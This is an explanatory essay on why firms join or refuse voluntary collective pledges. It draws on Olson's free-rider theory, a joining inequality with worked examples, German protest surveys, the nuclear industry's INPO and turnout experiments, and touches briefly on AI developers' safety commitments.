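# Why firms join, or refuse to join, voluntary collective commitments

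## What a firm weighs when asked to join a pledge

A voluntary collective commitment, or pledge, is a shared set of promises that firms can sign but are not legally required to. Chemical makers have signed pledges about pollution, timber companies about forests, and AI developers about how they test and control their most capable models. If enough firms keep the promises, everyone benefits, for example from cleaner air or a more trusted industry. But a firm usually gets most of that benefit whether or not it signs, so it may prefer to leave the work to its rivals. Social scientists have debated this kind of problem since the 1960s, mostly in relation to unions, protests and elections, and they still disagree about who joins and why.

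A pledge differs from a law because a firm can turn it down without breaking any rule, even under pressure to sign. In *Green Clubs*, a review of voluntary environmental programmes, Potoski and Prakash (2013) count participation as voluntary even when customers or campaigners use legal means to push a firm into it, as long as the state does not require it.

Firms enter both contracts and pledges voluntarily, but most pledges, unlike contracts, can't be enforced in court. Mazurek's *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms* describes several voluntary programmes that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran in the 1990s. Firms joined Green Lights, which promoted efficient lighting, by signing a nonbinding memorandum, and a firm that withdrew lost only the right to claim the benefits of membership, chiefly public recognition. To join the 33/50 programme, which targeted 17 toxic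 chemicals, a firm only had to send a letter stating that it was willing to cut its emissions by whatever amount it chose. Under Project XL, however, the EPA offered firms relief from existing regulations, and part of each agreement was legally enforceable.

A firm can also write its own policy. Potoski and Prakash point out that outsiders have some reason to distrust such a policy, because they often can't observe what the firm does and the firm can go back on its word. Shared rules are harder for any one member to change.

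A government, an industry body or an outside group usually drafts the promises and collects the signatures. The White House sponsored the accord of September 29, 2026, in which six technology firms accepted internal controls and independent audits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It had also collected commitments from AI developers in 2023. National trade associations in about 50 countries back Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme. The Forest Stewardship Council, a nonprofit, certifies forests that meet its standards.

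### Public goods and Olson's argument

A public good is a benefit that reaches everyone in a group, whether or not they helped produce it. Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to produce it. Before the 1960s, many scholars assumed that a group with a shared interest would act on it, much as a person acts on a personal one. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that a group might not act on its shared interest, even if every member is rational and agrees on the goal.

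Olson started with an ordinary competitive market. Every firm would like a higher price, and the price would rise if they all produced less. But a small firm that cuts its output alone loses sales and barely moves the price, so each firm wants the others to cut. Lobbying for a tariff works the same way, since a producer who pays no dues to the lobby gets the tariff anyway. Olson used the example of the state to answer the objection that loyalty or ideology might lead people to contribute anyway. States can draw on patriotism, a common culture and the usefulness of law and order, yet no major state in modern history has been able to support itself through voluntary contributions instead of taxes.

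Olson argued that a large group will fail to serve its shared interest unless someone coerces its members or offers them a benefit that goes only to those who join, which he called a "selective incentive". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom recounts that this claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The label is a little unfair, because Olson exempted small groups.

Olson's exemption for smaller groups may matter more for pledges than his general rule. He distinguished groups by whether one member's contribution makes a noticeable difference. In some small groups, which he called "privileged", a single member gains enough from the public good to pay for all of it alone. In a somewhat larger group no member would do that, but members still notice when one of them stops contributing and may stop too. Olson thought such a group might or might not provide the good. A missing contribution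 goes unnoticed only in a really large group, and there he expected the good not to be provided without coercion or members-only benefits.

Industries are often small groups. Olson cited a count of 421 American trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. Business as a whole is a much larger group. The National Association of Manufacturers nominally had a few thousand members when he wrote, and about 5 per cent of them supplied around half its money.

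Olson's theory predicts that lopsided bill when members differ in size. The largest member has the most to gain, so it pays for as much of the public good as suits it. The smaller members receive that same amount free, often more than they would have bought, and see no reason to add to it. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, but said he meant no moral judgment by the word. A group with one or two very large members is therefore more likely to provide some of the good than a group of equals, though it will still tend to provide less than would be best for all the members together.

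*Formal Models of Collective Action* (Oliver 1993) sets out two objections to Olson that have held up well, one of which concerns group size. Olson's equations give each member a share of the total gain, and shares shrink as the group grows. But many public goods aren't divided this way. Clean air is worth as much to me if a thousand more people breathe it. Whether a larger group makes collective action harder therefore depends on the case, and a model that shows a size effect does so because it assumes one.

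The other objection is that somebody has to pay for the members-only benefit, and paying for it is itself a contribution to a public good, open to the same free-riding. This seems right, and it helps explain why the sponsor matters. Green Lights cost $20.1 million in fiscal 1996, by Mazurek's figures, and the government could cover that from taxes, whereas a trade association has to raise the money from the same firms that are tempted to free-ride.

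### The joining inequality

All this fits into one line. Suppose n other firms have already joined. One more firm, if it looks only to its own gain, joins if

[p(n+1) − p(n)] × B + s > c

In the inequality, p(n) is the chance that the pledge achieves its aim with n members, B is what the firm gains if the pledge succeeds, s is the members-only benefit, and c is the cost of joining and doing what the pledge requires. A firm that joins can expect p(n+1) × B + s − c. A firm that stays out can expect p(n) × B, because the public good reaches it anyway. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the inequality.

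The inequality above adapts a theory of why people vote. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, addressed the finding that voting usually costs more than the voter can expect to gain. In the version given by Owen and Grofman, in *To vote or not to vote*, a citizen votes only if the chance of changing the result, multiplied by how much the citizen prefers one candidate to the other, exceeds the cost of going to the polls. The inequality above replaces the vote with a signature and adds s.

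Suppose the aim is worth $50 million to each firm, joining and complying costs a firm $4 million, and there is no members-only benefit. Suppose also that the chance of success rises in equal steps as firms join, from zero with no members to 90 per cent when every firm has joined.

| | 5 firms in the industry | 500 firms in the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in p from one more member | 18 percentage points | 0.18 percentage points |
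| Value of that rise to the firm | $9 million | $90,000 |
| Cost | $4 million | $4 million |
| Decision | Join | Stay out |
| Each firm's expected net gain if all join | $41 million | $41 million |

In the last row, each of the 500 firms stays out, even though each would be $41 million better off if they all joined than if none did. To get them to join, the sponsor would have to offer every firm a members-only benefit worth more than $3.91 million.

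Small groups can fail too. If the cost of joining rises to $10 million, none of the five firms joins, because each gains only $9 million from its own signature, even though each would come out $35 million ahead if all of them joined. If one of the five is a much larger firm that values the aim at $200 million, its own signature is worth $36 million to it, so it joins alone. The other four free-ride, a small example of what Olson called "exploitation", and the pledge has one member and an 18 per cent chance of success.

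The example holds B fixed as the industry grows, which is Oliver's assumption and is more favorable to large groups than Olson's. The 500 firms still fail because success here depends on the fraction of the industry that joins. If five particular firms could achieve the aim alone, each of their signatures would again be worth $9 million, regardless of how many others stayed out. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the general point that a small part of a large group may gain by acting alone. It adds that this smaller group then has its own free-rider problem, and that its members are also irritated by outsiders who benefit without contributing.

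### Joining, complying and staying

A single cost term, c, does not separate the decisions to sign, to do what the pledge requires, and to remain a member. Fees are usually a small part of the cost. Most of it, as Potoski and Prakash note, comes from meeting the obligations, and a firm can sign without meeting them, which is called shirking.

If membership brought $1 million in good publicity in the earlier example of an industry of 500 firms, a firm that intended to comply would still stay out, because it would gain $1.09 million and spend $4 million. A firm that intended to shirk would join, since it would spend only, say, $50,000 of staff time on signing and would get the publicity for as long as nobody checked. With numbers like these, the pledge could attract only firms that will do nothing for it, so a long list of members is weak evidence that anything has changed.

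A firm can also sign in good faith at little cost because it already planned to act. Only the extra cost that the pledge imposes belongs in c, so c is close to zero for such a firm. According to Mazurek, government auditors found that 593 of the 2,308 participants in Green Lights made, sold or installed lighting products. The auditors judged that these participants would probably have installed efficient lights anyway.

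A member deciding whether to stay weighs different things from a firm deciding whether to join. If it has already bought equipment and trained staff, it can't get that money back by leaving, and leaving publicly may hurt its reputation somewhat. So a firm may stay in a pledge that it would not join today. Sponsors can take advantage of this by tightening the rules once members have committed, and Potoski and Prakash think that fear of this may keep some firms from joining at all. Leaving openly is called exit, and defection is the general term for exit, shirking and staying out to free-ride. These three are easy to confuse but call for different remedies.

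### How firms differ from voters and protesters

Much of the theory was developed for large groups of people and doesn't fit firms well. There are few firms, so one signature can noticeably change the odds. Firms also meet repeatedly as competitors, customers and members of the same associations. The inequality takes the n other members as given, but in a small industry one firm's refusal may lead another to refuse. In the five-firm case with a cost of $10 million, if a firm expects its refusal to drive out one other member, its decision changes the odds by about 36 percentage points. That change is worth $18 million to the firm, so it joins after all.

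The people who decide whether a firm signs are not its owners. Olson observed that small shareholders rarely discipline managers, because a shareholder who makes the effort must share the benefit with all the others. An executive may therefore sign for reasons that have little to do with the company's B and c, such as personal standing or conviction, and a board may hold back for fear of liability.

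Firms also have to consider competition law, which forbids rivals to agree on things like prices and output. Mazurek lists the exclusion of competitors and restraint of trade among the theoretical dangers of voluntary agreements, but reports no case of either from the American programmes. The risk is presumably greater when firms promise to hold back a product than when they promise to publish test results.

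### Why a good chance of success is no reason to join

Most people find it strange that the inequality depends only on how much the firm would change p, not on the level of p. Suppose success is worth $50 million to the firm. If joining would raise a pledge's chance of success from 95 to 95.1 per cent, joining is worth $50,000. If it would raise the chance from 10 to 30 per cent, joining is worth $10 million. If joining either pledge costs between those two amounts, a firm that follows the inequality will join only the second, even though the first is much more likely to succeed.

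The firm would have the strongest reason to sign if its choice decided whether the group succeeded. A sponsor could try to arrange this by requiring every firm to sign before the pledge takes effect. Olson considered the idea in a footnote and rejected it, because every member could then hold out for a bribe. That danger seems greater in a cartel, where there is money to divide, than in a public safety pledge.

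People who organise collective action behave as if recruits care about p, the chance of success, and not only about how much their joining would change it. Protest groups work hard to convince possible recruits that the cause can win. In *Rational choice and the dynamics of collective political action*, Finkel and Muller (1998) interviewed the same West Germans more than once and found that the perceived chance of group success helped to predict who went on to protest. So did the belief that one's own participation mattered, and the first belief may influence only people who also hold the second.

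## Belief that the group will succeed and that it needs everyone

Confidence in a group could draw people in or tempt them to free-ride. Much of the evidence that it draws them in comes from surveys of protesters. Many West Germans marched in the 1980s, even though Olson's argument implies that ordinary people will stay at home and let others march for cleaner air or against nuclear missiles. *Personal Influence, Collective Rationality, and Mass Political Action* (Finkel, Muller and Opp, 1989) offered two explanations, the personal influence model and the collective rationality model.

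### Two ways around the free-rider argument

Both models assume that people are dissatisfied with some public good, such as clean air, and believe that a group could improve it by acting together. Olson's free-riders could believe this and still not take part, so each model adds a premise. In the personal influence model, people also believe that their own effort would noticeably improve the group's chances, a belief Finkel and Muller connect with a general sense of being politically capable. In the collective rationality model, people may feel ordinary, but they believe in the need for unity, meaning that the group can succeed only if everyone, or nearly everyone, takes part. Finkel and Muller later treated both as versions of a "collective interest model", in which dissatisfied people who expect the group to succeed will join if they think their own part is important for either reason.

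The slogan contradicts free-riders' assumption that the others will produce the public good without their help. If the group needs everyone, anyone who stays out prevents the good from being produced, and so can't enjoy it for free.

The joining inequality gives the same result. In the earlier pledge, worth $50 million to each firm and 90 per cent likely to succeed if all of them joined, a signature was worth $9 million in an industry of five. Now suppose that a single absence would ruin the pledge completely. If all the others have signed, the last firm's signature is worth the whole 90 per cent, or $45 million, and this is as true in an industry of 500 firms as in an industry of five. For a firm that expects all the others to join, the inequality becomes

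u × p × B + s > c

Here p is the chance of success if everyone joins, and u is the fraction of that chance that one firm's absence would destroy. The other terms are as before. In the earlier industry of 500 firms, where each signature raised the chance by the same amount, u was 0.002. A firm that believes the group has no chance unless every firm joins sets u at 1.

This explains why organisers stress the group's chance of success. Someone who thinks the group needs everyone believes that chance would be lost if they stayed out, so a higher chance gives them more reason to join.

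Because the terms multiply, a low value of one can cancel a high value of another. If the pledge has only a 5 per cent chance even with every firm on board, a firm that believes completely in unity values its signature at $2.5 million and won't pay $4 million to join. If the pledge has no chance, the firm values its signature at zero. Finkel and Muller similarly say that when a protest's cause is hopeless, even capable people realise that too few will turn up to make a difference, and appeals to unity have little effect.

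In a 1995 chapter on protest in Germany, Israel and Peru, Karl-Dieter Opp and co-authors argued that wanting a public good should move people to act only if they also think that the group can win and that their own part matters. They therefore multiplied each person's discontent score by scores for those beliefs. An older view held that political discontent drives people to rebel more or less by itself. Muller, Dietz and Finkel (1991) compared the two views using the case of Peru in *Discontent and the Expected Utility of Rebellion*.

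### What the German surveys found

Finkel, Muller and Opp tested their two models in 1989 on a national sample of West Germans and on samples from two communities where protest was common. The data supported the personal influence model for both legal and illegal protest, but the collective rationality model only for legal protest. This may be because petitions and marches need many people, while a dozen can occupy a building.

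Like nearly all the survey research of its time, that study measured beliefs and protest in the same interview, so nobody could tell which came first. Having marched last year may lead people to say that marches work. An earlier study by Muller and Opp had found that antinuclear activists who expected protest to have worse consequences for themselves were more ready to protest, which baffled other scholars. Finkel and Muller suspect that these activists decided to protest first and came to expect worse consequences afterwards.

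Finkel and Muller surveyed the same people twice to check whether beliefs in 1987 predicted protest between 1987 and 1989, after allowing for how much each person had protested before. Interviewers questioned 714 West German adults between November 1987 and January 1988, and reached 377 of them again about two years later. The people who dropped out differed very little from those who stayed. At each interview, respondents reported which of 13 activities they had taken part in over the previous two years, ranging from signing a petition to fighting with the police. At the second interview, 44 per cent reported none and about 11 per cent reported five or more.

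The score for group success was the product of answers to two sets of questions. One asked whether actions such as collecting signatures, demonstrating legally or blocking streets had "hurt" or "helped" the groups that tried them. The other asked how many local people with similar political views would be willing to do such things, from "none" to "almost all". A person could score low either because they thought protest doesn't work or because they thought nobody else would join in.

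The need for unity was measured by how far respondents agreed with two statements. The first was that "every individual member is necessary" for a political group to succeed, "no matter how large it is". The second was that "everyone must contribute a small part" if groups are to have a reasonable chance. The second is much weaker, and people could agree with it simply because it sounds fair.

The table shows Finkel and Muller's results when they included all the variables together. A standardised effect of 0.10 means that people one standard deviation higher on a belief protested about a tenth of a standard deviation more, with the other variables held constant.

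| Measured in 1987 | Standardised effect on protest, 1987–89 | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Protest in the previous two years | 0.23 | Yes |
| Dissatisfaction with public goods | 0.10 | Yes |
| Belief in group success | 0.10 | Yes |
| Belief in one's personal influence | 0.11 | Yes |
| Belief in the need for unity | 0.04 | No |
| Belonging to groups that encourage protest | 0.10 | Yes |
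| Six other members-only benefits | −0.07 to 0.05 | No |

Belief in the need for unity was the only one of the four collective interest variables without a significant effect of its own. This weakens the case for the collective rationality model but doesn't refute it. The unstandardised estimates were close, at 0.10 for unity (standard error 0.12) and 0.15 for group success (standard error 0.08), but the one for unity was much less certain. Finkel and Muller also counted legal and illegal acts on one scale, which may have hidden an effect that the 1989 study had found only for legal protest. The evidence still seems stronger for belief in success than for belief in unity, but the effect of belief in success was only narrowly significant, and Finkel and Muller used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for an effect in the expected direction to count as significant.

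They also tested whether the beliefs multiply each other's effects. They multiplied dissatisfaction, group success and personal influence together, leaving out unity because it had shown no effect. The product predicted later protest, and once they included it, none of the three beliefs improved the prediction on its own. With further controls for education, age and class, the product had a standardised effect of 0.16, larger than that of any other variable except past protest.

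The members-only benefits explained surprisingly little. They included money, the approval of friends and family, the enjoyment of politics and the satisfaction of standing up for one's beliefs. Adding all of them raised the share of variation the model explained from 20 to 21 per cent, and the only one with a significant effect was belonging to groups that encourage protest. Finkel and Muller accept that such benefits may work over periods shorter than two years. *Explaining Modes of Participation* (Bäck, Teorell and Westholm, 2011), which also followed people over time, found a larger role for them. Members-only benefits, but not collective ones, affected voting and party work, while both kinds affected protest and contacting officials. Neither result is strong evidence about firms, whose members-only benefits can be worth millions of dollars.

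### Taking part raises belief in success

Finkel and Muller also used the panel to test whether protest affected later beliefs. After allowing for their 1987 beliefs, people who had protested more between 1985 and 1987 believed more strongly in 1989 that groups succeed (standardised effect 0.10) and that they themselves had influence (0.12). Protest had no significant effect on belief in the need for unity (0.03). It also made people more likely to belong to groups that encourage protest, and more likely to say that protesting would make them feel good about standing up for their beliefs.

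This last belief had not predicted who would protest, so Finkel and Muller treat it as a rationalisation, in which people act first and then find that acting feels worthwhile. Belief in group success makes people somewhat more likely to take part, and taking part strengthens that belief, partly because protest groups try to build their members' confidence.

If firms behave like the protesters Finkel and Muller followed, a sponsor might do well to start with an easy pledge, because members who have seen it work would be more willing to sign a harder one. This is a guess, because no survey has followed firms in the same way. It is safer to say that executives who recall, years later, signing because they knew the pledge would work may have become sure of it only after they signed.

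In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, Lohmann (1997) criticizes a survey that Opp and two co-authors ran in Leipzig. In late 1990, they asked 1,300 residents to recall how much influence they thought they had during the demonstrations of autumn 1989. By then the Berlin Wall had fallen and East Germany had ceased to exist. Lohmann doubts that people would have given the same answers if the revolution had failed.

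### Whether such beliefs are rational

A more basic objection is that these beliefs are false. One more marcher doesn't change government policy, and a movement of 100,000 people doesn't need every one of them. *Rebellious Collective Action Revisited* (Klosko, Muller and Opp 1987) contains a debate over this. Muller and Opp had used a similar model to explain why rational citizens in New York and Hamburg might become rebels. Klosko objected that the model was not a rational choice explanation. Muller and Opp replied by clarifying their theory and stating more of its assumptions.

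Finkel and Muller gave a fuller answer in 1998. They took the objection to be that a false belief, such as an inflated idea of one's own influence, has no place in a theory of rational choice. They answered that people act rationally if they do what best serves their aims given their beliefs, even when they are poorly informed. They also questioned whether the beliefs are false, since people with more education, income and political skill tend to think they have more influence and may well be right.

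The first half of that answer is mostly about what to call the theory. If people protest because they misjudge their influence, the misjudgment still needs explaining, and they may drop the mistaken belief once they examine it. This matters more for firms than for marchers, because a firm can pay people to check its beliefs before it signs anything costly. The second half seems stronger, and it applies better to firms than to the protesters it was written for, because a firm in an industry of five is usually right to think its signature matters.

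Lohmann goes further and argues that people don't need to exaggerate their influence at all. In her example, ten people want to overturn a regime, and they succeed if at least three of them revolt. Success is worth 1 to each of them. Revolting costs each person some amount between 0 and 1, which only that person knows. It pays to revolt if the cost is below the chance of being pivotal, meaning that exactly two of the other nine revolt and one more person tips the balance. If everyone revolts whenever their cost is below some cutoff C, then C must satisfy

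36 × C² × (1 − C)⁷ = C

The left side is the chance that exactly two of the nine others revolt. The solutions are 0, about 0.04 and about 0.28. With the last of these, each person has a 28 per cent chance of revolting, and the revolt succeeds about 57 per cent of the time without anyone overestimating. If everyone overestimates their chance of being pivotal by a tenth, each person's chance of revolting rises only to about 30 per cent. With the cutoff near 0.04, overestimating makes people slightly less likely to revolt.

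Lohmann's example isn't about unity, but we can adapt it by changing one number, so that the revolt needs all ten people. Each person is then pivotal only if the other nine all take part, and the equation becomes C⁹ = C. Its only solutions in the range from 0 to 1 are 0 and 1 themselves, so either everybody revolts or nobody does.

The good outcome is also fragile. If people think each of the others is 95 per cent likely to turn up, the chance that all nine will is only 63 per cent, and anyone whose cost is above 0.63 stays at home. Once people foresee that, the chance falls below 2 per cent, and almost everyone stays at home.

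The two beliefs in the collective rationality model are hard to combine, because the more a group needs everyone, the more each member's choice matters but the less likely the group is to succeed. In a large movement, the chance that everyone turns up is close to zero, so people who sincerely say "united we stand" in a crowd of thousands are probably following a rule about doing their share rather than predicting that everyone will. A handful of firms that talk to each other can come much closer to the certainty that strict unity requires. When a group can succeed without everyone, a large expected turnout may discourage people from joining.

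### What success means for a pledge

The protesters' questions apply fairly well to firms. A firm considering a pledge can ask whether similar pledges have worked, and whether enough of its rivals will sign this one and keep it. As in the German surveys, a bad answer to either question is enough to make it lose confidence in the pledge.

Success is harder to define for a safety pledge than for a campaign against a missile base, which succeeds if the missiles are removed. A pledge might count as a success because every large firm signed it, because the signatories changed how they work, or because there were fewer accidents. A firm might also count it as a success if the government dropped a planned law. One of these outcomes can occur without the others. For example, every firm could sign and change nothing, and legislators might still be satisfied for a year or two.

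Firms in the same industry may judge the same pledge's chance of success quite differently because they want different things from it. A firm that wants fewer accidents will ask about inspections and enforcement. One that wants to avoid a law will care more about whether the pledge looks convincing, and may think its chance of success is excellent.

### When a pledge really needs everyone

Many pledges don't need every firm to join. If 29 of 30 chemical makers cut their emissions and one refuses, the air still gets cleaner by the amount the 29 cut. A sponsor who tells this industry that everything depends on unanimity is exaggerating, and firms will probably notice.

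A pledge to deny something to dangerous customers, by contrast, may lose nearly all its benefit if a single firm stays out. If the makers of synthetic DNA agree to refuse orders for the genes of deadly viruses, a buyer with bad intentions needs only one company that didn't sign. In such cases, it is close to literally true that the group needs everyone. Promises to hold back a profitable product can fail in a similar way, because customers move to a firm that hasn't joined. For this reason, some AI developers have tied their promises to what their rivals do.

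Shared reputation is a less clear-cut case. Outsiders usually can't see how carefully each firm in an industry works, so after a serious accident, customers, voters and regulators may lose trust in all of them. A careful firm then suffers for a careless one's mistake. The chemical industry, where the Responsible Care programme developed, had this problem. A firm in such an industry may still lack a good reason to join, even though the industry in one sense needs everyone.

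Suppose an industry has 50 firms. A firm that meets a common safety standard has a serious accident once in 1,000 years on average, and a firm that doesn't has one every 100 years. Each accident costs every firm in the industry $500 million in lost business and new rules. Meeting the standard costs a firm $10 million a year. Each firm's insurance covers damage to its own plant.

If 49 firms meet the standard, the remaining firm accounts for about 17 per cent of all the risk in the industry. By joining, it would prevent an average of 0.009 accidents a year. That is worth $4.5 million a year to the firm, less than the $10 million it would have to spend, so it stays out. Its joining would be worth about $220 million a year to the other 49 firms combined.

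The members feel a very strong need for unity here, which the firm outside hardly shares. None of the 50 firms would join on these terms, though each would be $215 million a year better off if they all did. But shared reputation does give the members a strong reason to pressure any firm still outside, and plenty of money to do it.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry is the best-known case of firms that took this seriously. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran the country's reactors responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants. No law or executive order created it. Jack Devanney, who writes an opinionated blog on nuclear power, describes its inspectors as experienced plant operators who knew where to look for trouble,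 and considers them far better than the government's. INPO is funded by its members, which include every company that operates a commercial nuclear power plant in the United States.

The title of Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, sums up the explanation from unity. An accident at one plant threatened every company in the industry, so each had a stake in how the others ran their reactors. Rees regards the outcome as a surprising success for self-regulation and evidence that an industry can govern itself as a kind of community.

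Devanney gives a more financial explanation. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on liability for nuclear accidents, reactor owners share the cost of an accident too big for one plant's own insurance, so in effect they insure each other. He adds that INPO membership is voluntary only in theory, because a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If that is right, insurance is a members-only benefit that no operator can do without. In the example of 50 firms, that benefit would add far more than the missing $5.5 million to the value of joining.

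A third explanation is that the government left the companies little choice. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that the accident led to more regulation and stricter enforcement, and credits what safety culture the industry had to protesters who had learned enough engineering to challenge individual plants. A company that refused the industry's own inspectors in the 1980s could have expected little leniency from the government's.

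Membership figures can't show why operators joined. Every operator did, and all of them faced the same shared reputation, insurance problem and regulator, so there are no outsiders to compare with the members. The timing offers a few clues. By Devanney's account, the owners already insured each other before the accident but only "belatedly" realised what this meant. Since their legal position had not changed, this suggests that a new sense of shared danger prompted them to found the institute.

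It's much less likely that this belief alone brought in the last reluctant company, because, as the example of 50 firms shows, an outsider gains too little from its own good behaviour. Insurance better explains why that company joined. The regulator probably helped too, but if fear of it had been the main reason members stayed, some might have left after the 1990s, when, according to The Nation, a Republican Congress targeted the stricter regime. INPO kept its full membership. Most plausibly, belief in unity led the companies to set up INPO and to want everyone in it, and insurance made staying outside impractical.

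Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, find that industry consortia were key to better safety in both nuclear power and aviation. They draw lessons for AI developers, including members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models. If nuclear operators joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) simply because they believed that one company's disaster would hurt them all, AI developers could hope to copy it by persuading each other of the same thing. But if insurance was a large part of why operators joined, persuasion may bring in only the AI companies that were already worried, and the others will need another reason to join.

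## Whether expecting others to join encourages or discourages joining

Sponsors often tell a reluctant firm that its rivals are about to sign. This may persuade the firm to join, because the pledge now looks likely to work, or it may lead the firm to leave the work to its rivals. Economists call decisions strategic complements if each party gains more from acting when others act, and strategic substitutes if each gains less. Decisions to buy a telephone are complements because a telephone is useless until other people own one, while decisions to call the fire brigade to a neighbour's house are substitutes because one call is enough.

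In the joining inequality, p(n+1) − p(n) is the amount by which one more member raises the chance of success. Firms' decisions are complements if this amount grows as more firms join, and substitutes if it shrinks. The cost of joining and the members-only benefit can also change with the number of members, but the first examples below hold them fixed.

### Which pledges produce which

Suppose an industry has two firms, success is worth $50 million to each, and joining costs $4 million. The table gives one firm's payoff in millions of dollars.

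| | Rival joins | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge needs both firms: join | 46 | −4 |
| Pledge needs both firms: stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Pledge needs only one firm: join | 46 | 46 |
| Pledge needs only one firm: stay out | 50 | 0 |

Each firm does best by copying the other if the pledge needs both firms, and by doing the opposite if one is enough.

The next table shows how much one of five firms gains by joining rather than staying out, in millions of dollars, depending on how many of its four rivals join. In the fourth column, each signature raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. In the fifth, successive signatures raise it by 40, 30, 20, 7 and 3 points.

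| Rivals that join | Needs all five | Needs any three | Each firm adds the same | Each firm adds less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 | +6 | +16 |
| 1 | −4 | −4 | +6 | +11 |
| 2 | −4 | +46 | +6 | +6 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 | +6 | −0.5 |
| 4 | +46 | −4 | +6 | −2.5 |

If a pledge needs all five firms to work, their decisions to join are complements, so each firm has more reason to join when it expects the others to. If each additional firm adds the same benefit, the decisions are neither complements nor substitutes, and a firm can decide without guessing what its rivals will do. If each additional firm adds less benefit than the one before, the decisions are substitutes, and expecting others to join discourages a firm from joining. In this last case, three firms join and two free-ride, even though a fourth firm's joining would cost $4 million and be worth $17.5 million to the five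 firms combined.

The pledge that needs any three firms is harder to classify. A firm rarely knows how many rivals will join, so suppose it thinks each of the four will join independently with probability q. Its signature decides the outcome if exactly two of them join, which has probability 6q²(1 − q)². If the pledge needs all five firms, its signature decides the outcome with probability q⁴.

If encouraging news raises q from 50 to 90 per cent, the value of the firm's signature on the pledge that needs everyone rises from about $3 million to $33 million, so the firm joins. For the pledge that needs three, the value falls from about $19 million to $2.4 million, so the firm drops out. Both pledges have become more likely to succeed, but the second now has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding without this firm. The firm joins that pledge only if q is between about 13 and 87 per cent, so too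 little confidence would also keep it out.

### Joining because the group doesn't need you

In the explanations so far, a firm joins only if its signature might make a difference. The political theorist Robert Goodin argues almost the opposite, that people join partly because the group could manage without them.

Goodin starts from surveys in which people are more willing to join a group they expect to succeed, even after researchers allow for how much influence people think they have. He infers that people like to be on the winning side whether or not they help it win. Baseball fans seem to behave this way. When a team's winning percentage drops by 10 per cent, attendance drops by 6 to 12 per cent the next year.

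He then argues that a group with spare members is more likely to win. A movement is stronger if other people can replace anyone who is arrested or killed, just as an aircraft is safer with backup systems. After opponents bombed his house during the Montgomery bus boycott, Martin Luther King told the crowd that the movement would continue without him. If spare members make success more likely, and people want to belong to groups that succeed, then being a spare member is no reason not to join.

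The collective interest model implies that people join because they think they are needed. Goodin cites Finkel and Muller's German survey as evidence, but it only partly supports him, because a good chance of success seemed to matter mostly to people who thought they could contribute to it.

Goodin's argument in effect adds a members-only benefit that rises with the chance of success. If belonging to a successful group is worth w, the chance of success is p, and joining means giving up c, a spare member joins when w × p > c. For a marcher, c may be a free afternoon, so a little pride is enough. A firm would have to value being associated with the group's success at more than the $4 million it spends, and if it wanted only that association, it could sign and then shirk. Baseball fans are also a poor comparison, because they pay to watch a game and don't contribute to a public good.

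His point about spare members applies better to firms. A firm that joins a pledge needing all five members loses its $4 million if a single rival drops out, so joining is safer when the pledge can survive an exit or two.

### Experiments on protest turnout

Several teams of researchers have changed people's expectations about turnout and then checked who took part. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, studied 1,234 students in Hong Kong before the annual pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. A week before the march, the researchers asked the students whether they planned to go and what share of the other students in the study they thought planned to go. The true share was 17 per cent. On the day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a random two-thirds of the students. The figure raised expectations among students who had guessed too low and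 lowered them among those who had guessed too high. Two weeks after the march, the researchers asked the students whether they had gone.

| First guess about others' plans | Marched, without seeing the figure | Marched, after seeing the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Too high | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students were less likely to march after learning that more people planned to go than they had thought, and more likely to march after learning that fewer did. Cantoni and colleagues estimate that expecting turnout to be one percentage point higher cut a student's own chance of marching by about half a percentage point, though they warn against taking this number too literally. Only 37 students marched, and the drop among those who had guessed too low is weak evidence by itself. But the most obvious biases would have pushed the result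 the other way. Students who wanted to please the researchers, or who took popularity as a sign of a good cause, would have been more likely to march on hearing that others planned to.

The students also believed that bigger marches were more likely to succeed, so the figure probably made some of them more confident of success. Yet fewer students marched, which counts against Goodin's argument in this case.

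Free-riding may not be the whole explanation. The students thought a larger march was more likely to provoke a crackdown, and some may have wanted to show their commitment by turning up when few others would. Cantoni and colleagues think that expecting others to join is more likely to encourage joining in a single uprising against a dictator, where a crackdown is almost certain and a large crowd spreads the risk.

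Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021) used nearly the same design in *Free-Riding for Future* to study the climate strike of 20 September 2019. They surveyed 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne, who guessed on average that 25 per cent of respondents would attend their local protest; 11 per cent did. The researchers told about two-thirds of the sample the share of respondents in their city who planned or were inclined to go, which ranged from 32 to 37 per cent. Each extra percentage point of expected turnout reduced a person's chance of attending by about 0.67 percentage points.

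Without the experiment, the same data would have suggested the opposite, because people who expected a larger turnout were slightly more likely to attend. Keen protesters probably know other keen protesters, and so expect more people to come. This is a reason to be careful with surveys that link confidence to participation, although Finkel and Muller reduced the problem by allowing for past protest. Perino adds in Universität Hamburg's *Local Protests Increase Reach* (2023) that some people dislike crowds and full trains. Firms don't share that dislike, so the German figure may overstate how much they would free-ride.

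Party activists behaved like the marchers. In *Political Activists as Free Riders*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2023) told randomly chosen canvassers from a European party how much canvassing their peers planned to do. Those who had underestimated their peers' plans then planned less canvassing themselves, and did less.

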